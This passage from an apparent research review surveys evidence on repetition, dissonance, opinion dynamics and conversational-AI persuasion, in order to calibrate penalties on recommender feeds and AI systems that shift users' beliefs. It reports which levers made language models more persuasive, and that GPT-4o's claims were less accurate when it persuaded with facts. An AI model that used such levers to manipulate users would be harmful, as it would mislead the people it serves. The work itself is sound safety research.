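The first showing added 0.62 points, but the logarithm predicts only 0.23. A penalty based on the logarithm would therefore penalize the feed less than half as much as it should for the first showing and too much for later ones. The second rule fits better, partly because it has three adjustable numbers instead of two. However, the text-message ratings rose in a fairly straight line when Fazio and colleagues plotted them against the logarithm. The difference may come from timing. Hassan and Barber's participants sat through more than 400 showings in about an hour and may have stopped paying attention, whereas the text messages arrived over two weeks. A feed is more like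 the text messages, so the logarithm is a reasonable default as long as the designer gives the first showing its own, larger value.

In one older experiment, perceived truth did not rise further after the first repeat, although participants encountered the statements in six sessions. They judged the statements' truth every time, which may have weakened the effect.

Fazio and colleagues also asked why the gains shrink. Existing theories held that repetition makes a statement familiar and that people take unusual familiarity as a sign of truth. They built these assumptions into a computer model of memory called MINERVA 2. Each reading stores a copy with 60% of the statement's features. To judge a statement, the model compares it with every stored copy, cubes each similarity score and adds up the results. The rating depends on how far this total exceeds the usual total for other statements.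 A 60% copy contributes 0.6³, or about 0.22, and fifteen such copies contribute fifteen times as much, so the model's ratings don't level off, whereas people's do.

The model matched the data much better when familiar statements left poorer copies. A 40% copy, for example, contributes only 0.06. Fazio and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to what they have already seen, but don't claim to have shown that this is the cause. If it is, a feed could partly avoid the shrinking gains by presenting an old claim in a way that draws people's attention again.

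### Delay

The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. In Ye and colleagues' data, the average g was 0.46 on immediate tests and 0.25 on tests more than a week later, but there was no steady decline with other features held constant. Those figures compare different studies, which makes the effect of delay hard to isolate. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) varied the delay directly in an experiment with 567 people. The effect was largest within minutes and smaller after days or weeks, but still present after a month.

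Hassan and Barber's participants rated statements half a point truer a week after seeing them once, so a penalty based on overnight forgetting would be too low. Feed designers would most like to know how long the effect of thirty showings lasts, but no experiment has yet measured this.

The spacing of repeats may matter less. Fazio and colleagues found no difference between statements they sent on consecutive days and those they sent every few days. But the consecutive messages were also the most recent, so the advantages of spacing and recency could have cancelled each other out.

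### Claims that people have reason to doubt

Researchers found that repeating the claim that the earth is a perfect square did not change how true people rated it, but this may only be because the rating scale could not register a small change. Adding 0.2 to the log odds of a belief held with probability 0.010 raises the probability only to 0.012, and a person would answer "definitely false" both times. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) made this case in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, using a simulation and a preregistered experiment. Aktepe and Heck have since developed the simulation into a formal Bayesian model.

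An earlier study found that repetition raised the perceived truth of trivia about four times as much as that of conspiracy theories, but its participants found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, paired each conspiracy theory with a false trivia statement that people found equally believable. Among 296 Americans, seeing a statement once beforehand raised its truth rating by 0.08 points for conspiracy theories and 0.15 for trivia. The difference was not significant in the main analysis (p = 0.061) and was barely significant in a secondary one. Both gains are much smaller than the half point in Hassan and Barber's experiments, where the statements were more believable. A designer who works in rating points should therefore use a smaller b for claims that users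 find far-fetched.

Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repetition. Repeating the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal makes people more willing to believe it, even when they know that the fastest is the cheetah. But people rely on repetition most when they have no relevant knowledge or can't easily recall it. In one experiment, older adults who knew the facts resisted the effect better than younger ones.

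Opposing attitudes don't seem to prevent the effect either. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024), people who accept climate science saw some claims that fitted their views and some that a sceptic would make. Seeing a sceptical claim once before raised its rating by 0.48 points in the first experiment and 0.63 in the second. Ratings of claims that fitted participants' views rose slightly more, but the difference was not significant. This resembles the parallel movement that Guess and Coppock found with arguments, although here the repetition added no new argument. The sceptical claims started near the middle of the scale, so the participants had not firmly rejected them.

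Repetition can also reduce belief if people see it as an attempt to persuade them. Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme, who stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty. In their statistical model, repetition made the claim seem truer, but it also lowered belief by making readers trust the speaker less and suspect persuasion. The size of each influence is uncertain because the researchers measured suspicion but didn't manipulate it. A user model could subtract a suspicion term from its estimate of the user's belief, and increase that term as one speaker or advertiser repeats a claim. The term should be smaller when the repeats seem to come from unrelated accounts, because the user then has less reason for suspicion.

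### Differences between people

In the Truth Effect Database, the effect varies more between people than between experiments or statements. On the 0-to-1 scale, it averages 0.08, with a standard deviation across people of 0.10. A designer might therefore want to give each user their own value of b, but this makes sense only if a person who is susceptible today will also be susceptible next month.

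Two studies from 2025 conflict on whether people differ reliably in how much repetition makes statements seem true to them. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, tested 543 people in five sessions over 33 days and collected about 200 judgements from each person. They found stable differences, with an effect close to zero in some people and large in others. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, tested 166 people twice, a week apart, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two results. Even within a session, people's results on one half of the statements barely predicted their results on the other half.

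Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026), in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, reanalysed 32 studies to find out when an experiment can measure such differences. Reliability, the correlation expected between two runs of the same test, is:

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

Each person judges L old statements and L new ones. The signal-to-noise ratio γ is the real spread between people divided by the random spread in one person's answers. The median γ across studies was 0.41. At that value, 20 old and 20 new statements give a reliability of 0.63, and reaching 0.80 takes about 48 of each.

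Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that Calio and colleagues used too few statements, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 20 of each should have given a reliability well above zero if γ had been typical. The experiment also had most of the features that Zajdler and Schnuerch recommend, including an online sample of non-students, obscure trivia and a short delay. But its average effect was small, about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, and differences between people tend to be small in studies with small average effects.

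Measuring b for each person may not be worthwhile if the penalty is on lasting change. In Henderson and colleagues' data, the spread between people fell from 0.29 immediately after exposure to 0.04 a week later, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the database, the spread fell less, from 0.11 on the same day to 0.08 later, on a scale from 0 to 1. People may differ mainly in whether they notice that a statement feels familiar because they have just read it, and a week later few of them can remember where they read it.

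If a designer lets b vary, a distribution that stops at zero is probably a better choice than a bell curve. A bell curve with an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would mean that repetition makes about a fifth of people more doubtful. *The truth revisited*, a reanalysis of eight data sets, found signs of such people, but De keersmaecker and colleagues later found nobody in whom the reversal was stable.

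### Whether believing repeated claims is a mistake

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, argue that believing repeated claims is rational when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes, because such a source is more likely to repeat a fact than to make the same mistake twice. If the source never made mistakes, hearing a claim once would be enough reason to believe it. If it mostly told falsehoods, a repeated claim would be more likely to be false.

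In a simplified version of the argument, a source chooses each message afresh from 100 true and 100 false statements that sound equally plausible, and picks a true one 80% of the time. Each true statement then has a 0.8% chance of being the next message, and each false one has a 0.2% chance, so every appearance of a statement has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of its being true. A listener who initially gives a statement a 0.50 probability of being true should raise that to 0.80 after hearing it once, 0.94 after hearing it twice and 0.98 after hearing it three times. The gains shrink, as they do in the experiments. If the source picked true statements only 20% of the time, the probability should fall to 0.20 after one hearing and 0.06 after two.

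Orchinik and colleagues tested this by showing nearly 5,000 people 16 news headlines in three rounds. For half the participants, 12 of the headlines were true, and for the other half only 4 were. Repetition raised belief by about 2 points on a 100-point scale overall, and the effect was about 1.5 points larger in the mostly true set. According to the full paper, most people who saw the mostly false set showed no effect, and some lowered their belief in repeated headlines. A second study used statements by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and trust in the speaker predicted the repetition effect better than the other factors tested. Trust in either man is hard to separate from party loyalty, so the first study is the stronger evidence.

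These results support the view that the effect comes from a sensible habit, but the habit can still produce mistakes. Hassan and Barber chose at random which statements to show 27 times and which to show once, so the extra showings were no evidence that a statement was true, yet they raised ratings. Repetition in a feed that repeats whatever holds attention is just as uninformative if true and false claims hold attention equally well. If false claims hold it better, repetition is a reason for doubt, and users who trust it will be wrong more often than chance.

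A designer can therefore examine how the feed selects claims to repeat without settling whether users are irrational. If the feed repeats a claim because independent sources keep confirming it, each repetition is evidence, and it may be right to exempt the resulting change in belief from the penalty. The penalty should cover the whole change when the feed repeats a claim because people tapped on it. It may also need to be larger for feeds that are usually accurate, because their users have learned to trust repetition.

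## Which effects are known well enough to carry numbers

The designer of the magnesium feed now has five effects to choose from, and psychologists have attached at least one number to each. Few of these numbers are ready for an objective that a system will optimize. An effect should pass six tests before it contributes to a penalty:

1. Reliable sign: the effect goes in the same direction in nearly every setting like the designer's. If the sign is wrong, the system earns a bonus for causing the change.
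2. Bias-corrected size: the estimate comes from large preregistered replications, or from a meta-analysis that corrects for publication bias.
3. Known dose-response shape: researchers have measured the effect at several doses, including doses as high as the system will deliver.
4. Known spread across people: researchers know how much people differ, and whether the same people stay susceptible.
5. Known duration: measurements at several delays show how fast the change fades.
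6. Transfer: the effect appears where the AI acts, in a feed or a conversation, as well as in the laboratory.

Uncorrected effect sizes can be far too large. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) retested ten findings whose original authors had objected in advance to the design of an earlier replication. The researchers revised the procedures with expert reviewers, then ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 for the revised versions and 0.04 for the old ones, which weakens the common defence that a finding failed to replicate because the replicators got the procedure wrong. Across all the evidence, the median correlation was 0.07, against 0.37 in the original papers, and the effects were on average 78% smaller. Nine of the ten findings had already failed to replicate once, so a designer shouldn't cut every published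 effect by 78%.

### What a replicated average leaves out

Of the five effects, the illusory truth effect has the most thorough meta-analysis, but it still gives a designer a very wide range. The prediction interval calculated earlier runs from −0.52 to 1.26 around the average of 0.37. It uses the variances that Ye and colleagues estimated, 0.071 within studies and 0.131 between them. It assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, that the variance estimates are exact, and that the new setting resembles a random draw from those psychologists have studied. It depends little on how Ye and colleagues filled in missing statistics, because the two variances total about 0.20 under all three of their methods.

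Under these assumptions, the true effect in a new setting has a 55% chance of being less than half or more than twice the average. An error of that size was enough to change whether the feed showed the magnesium post a second time.

Knowing the features of the setting narrows the interval by only 13%. Such features explain 37% of the variance between studies, and removing that share reduces it from 0.131 to 0.083. The interval then runs from −0.41 to 1.15 if its centre stays the same. The chance of being wrong by more than a factor of two is still 49%. Even if the features explained all the variance between studies, the variance within studies would leave an interval from −0.16 to 0.90.

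Some of this variation, however, comes from experiments that marked statements as true or false, so it should not worry a designer whose feed marks nothing. A rough calculation from the averages for marked and unmarked statements suggests that the markings account for nearly a quarter of the total variance. Without them, the interval would be about −0.35 to 1.21, so much of the apparent risk of a negative effect comes from experiments that told people a claim was false.

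Expressing effects as g also adds variation, because the same rise in rating points gives a smaller g when the standard deviation is larger. Ye and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with relatively more dispersed ratings. A designer can avoid this problem by taking the effect in rating points from experiments that used the same scale.

### Small and variable effects of message design

Wide prediction intervals are normal in persuasion research. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each meta-analysis compared two versions of a message, such as one with a story and one without. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of 0.10, or a d of about 0.20. In 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values,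 so the version that usually works better could easily do worse in a new study. The table gives some examples.

| Design choice | Studies | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided message | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Story rather than no story | 34 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Strong rather than weak threat | 48 | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
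| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More rather than less evidence | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Odd phrase before a sales pitch | 14 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |

The interval for the effect of argument strength extends below zero, which is awkward for the elaboration likelihood model. Researchers who follow Petty and Cacioppo choose strong arguments because those arguments did better in a pretest, so the effect should be reliably positive.

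The last row covers disrupt-then-reframe, a technique in which a salesperson says something slightly confusing, such as a price in pennies, just before giving a reason to buy. The prediction interval is almost as narrow as the confidence interval for the average effect, so there was no detectable variation in the effect across the 14 studies. But the studies averaged only 79 people each, and real variation is easy to miss with samples that small.

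O'Keefe and Hoeken then looked for conditions under which the effects would be larger or steadier. They divided the studies by features of the message or the audience, and 90 of the 93 resulting intervals still included both positive and negative values. When they divided the studies by two features at once, 211 of 214 intervals did. Better conditions may still exist, since only half of the design choices had enough studies to test even one condition.

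These figures compare one message with another, so two messages that both persuade people strongly will show a small difference. They are relevant to a feed that chooses between two posts about magnesium, but they don't measure how much either post changes a user's mind compared with no post at all.

### Cognitive dissonance as a warning

A designer might easily have added cognitive dissonance to the model as a sixth effect. Leon Festinger's 1957 theory, among the most influential in psychology, holds that inconsistent thoughts make people uncomfortable, and that they often remove the discomfort by changing an attitude. In the standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view. The theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will come to agree with it more, because they can't blame the experimenter. If so, an assistant that asks a user to draft a speech for the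 other side should change her attitude more when it adds that the decision is entirely hers.

Two meta-analyses had put the effect of choice on attitude change at 0.81 and 0.51 standard deviations. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested it in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled their study on a 1983 experiment with 30 people that found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. They kept 3,822 of their 4,898 participants for the main analysis. Some participants wrote arguments for raising their university's tuition fees after a reminder that taking part was voluntary. Others argued for the same increase without the reminder, and a third group wrote on a neutral topic.

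On a nine-point scale, support for higher fees averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. The effect of choice was −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04). But both averages were higher than the neutral group's 2.14, and the reminded writers scored 0.26 standard deviations above that group. A designer who trusted the theory would have assigned a large effect to the reminder, which had no detectable effect, and overlooked the effect of writing the essay.

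Cindy and Eddie Harmon-Jones objected that people who got no reminder still felt fairly free to refuse, at 4.4 on a nine-point scale, so both groups may have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes because of it. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied that participants in the same condition had reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, whose authors still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also listed about 100 earlier studies of this kind, none of which were preregistered and most of which had fewer than 25 people in each condition.

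In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, comparing people by how free they said they felt instead of by whether they got the reminder. People who argued for higher fees moved towards that position only if they said they felt very free to choose. This fits the theory, but Sleegers and colleagues point out that people with strong views may both feel less free to write the essay and be harder to persuade. The reanalysis also would not help a designer much, because an assistant can control what it says about choice but not how free the user feels.

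Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, defend the original literature more generally. Only four of the 36 multi-site replication projects they found succeeded. They suspect that many of the others failed because replicators can publish whatever they find and so take less trouble to engage participants. They also note that a study can't test its hypothesis if its manipulation doesn't work. In the dissonance replication, the reminder did make people feel much freer (6.5 against 4.4), so that study is not a clear example of a failed manipulation.

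Even if Baumeister and colleagues are right, an effect that appears only when an experimenter works hard to hold people's attention will probably not appear in someone scrolling a feed. It might still appear in a long conversation with an assistant.

### Persuasion by conversational AI

Large experiments have now directly measured how much AI assistants change people's attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade each person to take a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much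 various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Different post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
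| Personalization | 0.4 |

Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. The advantage of conversation is less certain than the sample size suggests, because some smaller studies had not found it.

The amount of information mattered a great deal, with each additional checkable claim associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Two approaches from research on persuasion, moral reframing (putting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out their experiences), did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. These results support models in which people update on what they read, and they agree with the result for amount of evidence in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. But the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts that differed in more than their number of claims, so it isn't a measured dose-response curve.

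The finding fits the elaboration likelihood model less clearly than it seems to, because the experiments didn't measure elaboration. People may have thought about the claims, as on the central route, or they may have taken a long list of facts as a sign that the position was sound. The experiments do show that messages with more information can be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, raters judged 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A designer who exempted all attitude change caused by arguments would exempt the most persuasive approach in the study, including its inaccurate claims.

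Personalization added less than one point under every method tested, including those that used participants' age, politics and reasons for their views. Arguments that persuade one person therefore seem to persuade most others about as well, which matches the parallel movement that Coppock found. People who initially disagreed with the model's position moved 15.2 points, which was more than average. They had more room to move, but the result is hard to reconcile with strong resistance or backfire.

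We can learn little about psychology from the effect of model size, since no theory of attitude change includes model size as a variable. The effect does suggest that a user model should describe a message by its contents rather than by the system that wrote it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, so a penalty calibrated on the older version would have been about a quarter too low for the newer one.

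In the follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. This single measurement isn't enough to determine how the effect fades over time. Suppose a conversation moves a user by 10 points, 39% of the change is left after 30 days, and the system is penalized each day by the number of points that remain. If the change shrinks by the same percentage each day, the penalties add up to about 320 over a year. If it drops to 39% overnight and then stays there, they add up to about 1,430.

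Two features of the trials limit how far the figures apply elsewhere. The researchers paid people to talk about politics with a model that was trying to persuade them, so an assistant that answers ordinary questions probably changes attitudes less. But the trials ended in May 2025, and today's models are much more capable, so they may change attitudes more.

### Grades for the five effects

In the table below, "good" means a designer could use the existing evidence now, "partial" means the evidence is narrow or conflicting, and "poor" means there is no usable estimate.

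| Effect | Sign | Size | Dose | Spread | Duration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Bayesian updating | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Motivated reasoning | Partial | Partial | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Elaboration likelihood | Partial | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor |
| Mere exposure | Partial | Poor | Partial | Poor | Poor | Partial |
| Repetition and truth | Good | Good | Good | Partial | Partial | Partial |

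The direction of near-Bayesian updating is well supported, since people on average move towards the evidence, whatever their politics. The size depends on the task, with values of β from below 0.4 to above 1. Augenblick and colleagues measured how updating varies with the strength of a single signal, but not how people update on evidence that arrives over weeks. Hill's participants varied widely, and his averages don't show who will ignore the next signal. The best evidence on duration is the one-month follow-up, which measured political attitudes rather than beliefs. The AI trials confirm that information changes people's views in conversation, but they give no value for δ or β.

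The direction of the effect for motivated reasoning is only partly established because some good experiments found no motive. Thaler's estimate of 0.18 held up in a replication, but the wider evidence is consistent with anything from 0 to 0.4. His experiment used one message per question and measured judgements immediately, so it can't show how the effect changes with more messages or how long it lasts. Numeracy was the leading candidate for predicting who is most biased, but it failed in the largest test. In the AI trials, people who disagreed with the model changed their views more than others did, so the trials showed no resistance for a designer to quantify.

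For the elaboration likelihood model, evidence supports the claim that argument quality matters more when people think, but the claim about famous sources still rests on small experiments. The only effect size from a large replication concerns need for cognition. That result also gives a slope for differences between people, so the spread gets a partial grade. Nobody has a scale for measuring how much a scrolling user elaborates, so there is no number for the dose. There is evidence that thoughtful change lasts longer, but it doesn't include a rate of decay. The online test with advertisements failed to create the conditions it needed.

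Mere exposure usually increases liking for new and neutral images, but not for faces in recent experiments, and its effect on things people dislike is unclear. Bornstein's average dates from 1989, long before the correction that Ye and colleagues applied. The experiments include many showings, but the rules that fit them give different predictions after about twenty. The experiments compared average ratings, so they don't show how much individuals differ or how long a gain in liking lasts. Music streaming data come from a real platform, but the listeners mostly chose what they heard.

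Repetition makes most claims seem truer if nobody has marked them as false, and the estimate of the average effect is corrected for bias. Two teams found similar curves, one for up to 16 showings and the other for up to 27, provided that the first showing is given its own value. Researchers know how much the effect varies between people but disagree about whether those differences are stable. A single showing still has an effect after a month, but nobody knows how long the effect of thirty showings lasts. Studies with text messages and mock Instagram posts come close to the conditions of a real feed, but the weak average effect for headlines is a reason for caution.

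### Whether a penalty needs precise effects

Someone might look at these grades and conclude that impact penalties on users are premature. The argument has four premises:

1. The system computes its penalty from the shift that the user model predicts.
2. If the predicted shift is wrong by some factor, the penalty is wrong by the same factor.
3. An error of a factor of two can change which action the system chooses.
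4. Even for repetition, such an error is about as likely as not in a new setting.

The conclusion is that a penalty based on these effects will often select the wrong action, so designers should not use one.

The first two premises follow from the penalty formula, as long as distance is linear. The third holds only for close decisions. In the magnesium example, the second showing gained 0.3 in attention and had a penalty of 0.4. If it had gained only 0.05, halving the penalty would not have changed the decision. The fourth premise comes from the prediction interval and depends on the same assumptions.

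The conclusion goes too far because leaving out the penalty sets the effect of repetition to zero, which is also a choice of number. Given the interval above, 0.37 is closer to the true effect than zero is in about two-thirds of new settings.

A penalty only has to rank policies correctly if the designer wants to know which of several policies changes users least. Thirty showings of a claim change a belief more than five do, whatever the exact size of the effect, and Carroll and colleagues' learned model put the recommenders in the right order even though it got some scores wrong. But the system maximizes reward minus penalty, so the size of each effect can change which policy it chooses.

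Suppose three policies show a claim 1, 5 and 30 times and earn task rewards of 1.0, 1.5 and 1.8, respectively. The predicted shift is b · ln(1 + n), where n is how many times the claim is shown and b is 0.35. The weight λ is 1.

| Showings | Total if b is really 0.175 | Total if b is 0.35 | Total if b is really 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

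The shifts have the same order in every column, but the best policy shows the claim 30 times in the first column, 5 times in the second and once in the third.

The designer can get around this without learning b, because the total depends only on λ multiplied by b. If b is set to half its true value, doubling λ corrects the error exactly. A platform could survey its users, compare them with a group that saw a different feed, and raise λ until the measured change was acceptable.

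That remedy fails when the model makes different errors for different content. By Ye and colleagues' averages, a feed that repeats ten trivia claims causes a total shift of 4.1, and one that repeats fifteen headlines causes about 2.6. A model that applies 0.37 to everything predicts 3.7 and 5.6, which puts the two feeds in the wrong order, and no value of λ can correct that. More generally, if the effects in two settings vary independently around 0.37 with the spread calculated earlier, a policy that the model expects to have twice the impact of another has only a 64% chance of having the larger impact.

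Training makes these errors worse because it searches for policies with low predicted penalties, including those whose predictions are low only by mistake. Suppose 100 policies have equal rewards and equal true impacts, and the model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.45. The lowest predicted impact will on average be about 1.1 too low, three times the average effect of repetition.

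A rough penalty on repetition is therefore defensible for comparing a few finished feeds with similar content, especially if λ is set using survey data. But training a system that can trade off repetition against flattery, famous sources and new evidence requires knowing the relative sizes of all those effects, and only repetition has a good grade for size.

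## Combining the effects in one model and one penalty

A post in a feed usually has several effects at once. A post about magnesium may repeat an old claim, cite a new trial and come from a famous doctor, and a user who has just bought magnesium tablets would like its claims to be true. To predict what she will believe afterwards, a designer has to combine all these effects in one update rule. Researchers have already built such rules, mostly to study how opinions spread through a population.

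### Several theories in one formula

Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder (2021), in *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics*, simulated people who change their attitudes in response to one another's messages. As *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024) sets it out, their update rule is:

change in a = α · credibility · polarity · similarity · [ρ(m − a) + (1 − ρ)m]

Here a is a person's attitude, m is the attitude that a message expresses, and α is how strongly messages affect her. Credibility is a number attached to the source. The other two multipliers are:

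polarity = (M² − a²) / M²

similarity = Lᵏ / (Lᵏ + |m − a|ᵏ)

Attitudes run from −M to M, and polarity makes people with extreme attitudes harder to move. Similarity represents motivated cognition by weakening messages that are far from what the person already thinks. L is the distance at which a message loses half its force, and k sets how sharply the force drops around that distance.

The expression in square brackets combines two theories of how a message changes a person's attitude. Under assimilation (ρ = 1), the message moves her attitude towards the one it expresses. Under contagion (ρ = 0), a favourable message makes her more favourable whatever she thought before. Suppose attitudes run from −5 to 5 and a user at 2 reads a mildly favourable post at 1. Assimilation makes her less favourable, contagion makes her more favourable by the same amount, and at ρ = 0.5 her attitude doesn't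 change.

The two theories also predict different attitudes across a population. If everyone starts at 1, assimilation leaves them there, while contagion has them push each other up towards 5. In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, both mechanisms produced consensus, but contagion produced it at an extreme position. Motivated cognition split the population into opposing camps or several fragments. Polarity and source credibility had little effect on the overall spread of attitudes, though a credible source could still strongly affect the person reading it.

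The similarity term is always positive, so it allows for resistance but not for backfire. With L and k both at 2, assimilation moves a person most when a message is two points away, and only 60% as much when it is six points away. Experiments on individuals give little support for such a strong discount. Guess and Coppock found that opposing camps moved by similar amounts, and in an online experiment in *Polarization on Social Media*, people moved towards opinions they disagreed with.

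Data on whole populations seem to support a stronger discount. Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023), in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, fitted a model of this type to 1,235 distributions of trust in institutions from a European survey. The model reproduced most of them closely, except at extreme and neutral attitudes, and motivated cognition was crucial to the fit. But assimilation alone would make everyone's attitudes converge, so the model needs something to keep them apart, and the similarity term may have absorbed differences that come from people's own dealings with the police or the courts.

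Predicting change is a harder test than reproducing a distribution. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, note that modellers rarely check their exact formulas against data. Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, fitted four other opinion models to early rounds of the European Social Survey and used them to predict later rounds. They chose six questions on which opinion had shifted substantially, such as trust in the United Nations in Slovenia. None of the models consistently beat a forecast of no change. One of them, from *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data*, took its update rule from opinions measured before and after a social interaction, so a rule that fits a single interaction can still fail to predict change over two years.

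In Lorenz and colleagues' formula, a source's credibility affects careful and careless readers equally. Simulations of the elaboration likelihood model drop this assumption. In *Better Be Convincing or Better Be Stylish*, Mosler (2006) simulated a minority that wins over a majority with arguments or peripheral cues, and reproduced earlier laboratory results. In *Considering the Elaboration Likelihood Model for simulating hate and counter speech*, Schieb and Preuss gave each of four groups of Facebook users its own values for need for cognition and involvement. A designer using these rules would have to guess those values for real users.

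### Networks of beliefs

The models above mostly follow one attitude at a time, but a user who becomes more confident in magnesium may also warm to other supplements. Dalege, Galesic and Olsson (2024), in *Networks of beliefs*, represent a person's beliefs as numbers from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), with links between related beliefs. They assume that people try to reduce dissonance, which for two linked beliefs u and v is:

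dissonance = −ω · u · v

Here ω is the strength of the link. Suppose the user agrees slightly that magnesium works (0.33) and more firmly that supplements are useful (0.66), with a link of 0.4. The dissonance is −0.09. If she came to agree completely that magnesium works, it would fall to −0.26, so the model makes her more likely to move toward that belief than away from it, although she has learned nothing. The more she attends to consistency, the stronger this pressure. The full model also includes what she thinks her friends believe and what they actually believe.

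Two surveys of 973 and 669 Americans supported several predictions of the theory. For example, people who said that consistency mattered to them tended to hold extreme views for or against genetically modified food, and changed their views less after an educational message about its safety. These tests looked at the direction of effects. Dalege and colleagues chose the numbers for their simulations themselves, setting attention to 0.5 or 2.

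Others have taken the links from survey data. In *From cognitive coherence to political polarization*, Batzke, Steiglechner and colleagues (2025) found that simulated people polarized when they strove hard for coherent beliefs, especially when their belief systems had different structures. The modeller sets how much coherence matters, according to the description of their code, *Belief dynamics with coherence-seeking agents* (2024). That setting can decide the result. In a related simulation, *Understanding Mutual Social Influence When People Prefer Coherent Beliefs*, Edmonds, Steiglechner and colleagues (2026) found that a strong drive for coherence led to extreme beliefs and a weak one to moderate beliefs, while an intermediate drive produced opinions most like real ones.

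In *SimPol*, Freire, Cha and colleagues (2026) inferred networks for 23 European countries and put them into the model of Dalege and colleagues. Western European countries polarized much more than Eastern ones when people paid a lot of attention to their own consistency and little to other people. The gap largely closed when people also paid a lot of attention to others.

| Model | Estimated from data | Assumed |
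|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | None | Strength of every term |
| Gestefeld and Lorenz | Strength of the terms | Form of the rule |
| Dalege and colleagues | None in the simulations | Links and attention |
| Batzke and colleagues | Starting beliefs and links | Importance of coherence |
| Freire and colleagues | Links | Attention and random starting beliefs |

Links from a survey show which beliefs go together across people, but not what happens to one belief when another changes. Someone may trust both magnesium and herbal tea because a parent strongly believed in them. Talking her out of one wouldn't necessarily make her doubt the other.

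### A worked penalty

For a penalty on a single belief, a designer can start with a much smaller model. The numbers in this example are illustrative. A user thinks it 50% likely that magnesium helps people sleep. The feed shows her a post containing one argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, then repeats the post. Her multiplier on evidence, β, is 0.8. The argument counts once, and repetition adds a logarithmic term:

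log odds = 0.8 · ln 3 + b · ln(1 + n)

Here n is the number of showings, including the first. Her prior of 50% adds nothing. The penalty covers the difference between eight showings and a baseline of one.

| b | Belief after one showing | Belief after eight | Penalized shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | 70.7% | 0 points |
| 0.15 | 72.8% | 77.0% | 4.2 points |
| 0.30 | 74.8% | 82.3% | 7.5 points |

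If the seven extra showings earn a reward of 5 and each point of shift carries a penalty of 1, the feed repeats the post when b is 0.15 but not when b is 0.30.

The unit of the penalty matters too. If the user starts 95% sure, the seven extra showings add as much to her log odds, but with b at 0.15 they raise her belief by only 0.4 percentage points. A penalty in percentage points would therefore penalize the feed only about a tenth as much for repeating claims to people who already believe them. A designer who worries about entrenching people should measure the shift in log odds.

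The formula also assumes that the two effects are additive. Most experiments on repetition used bare trivia statements, so they don't show whether repetition adds as much when a claim comes with an argument.

### Different users behind the same answer

Suppose a survey finds that people who saw the post eight times are on average 77% sure of the claim. That result fits the user in the example, but also fits two quite different users equally well.

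| β | b | Belief after one showing | Belief after eight | Penalized shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 points |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 72.8% | 77.0% | 4.2 points |
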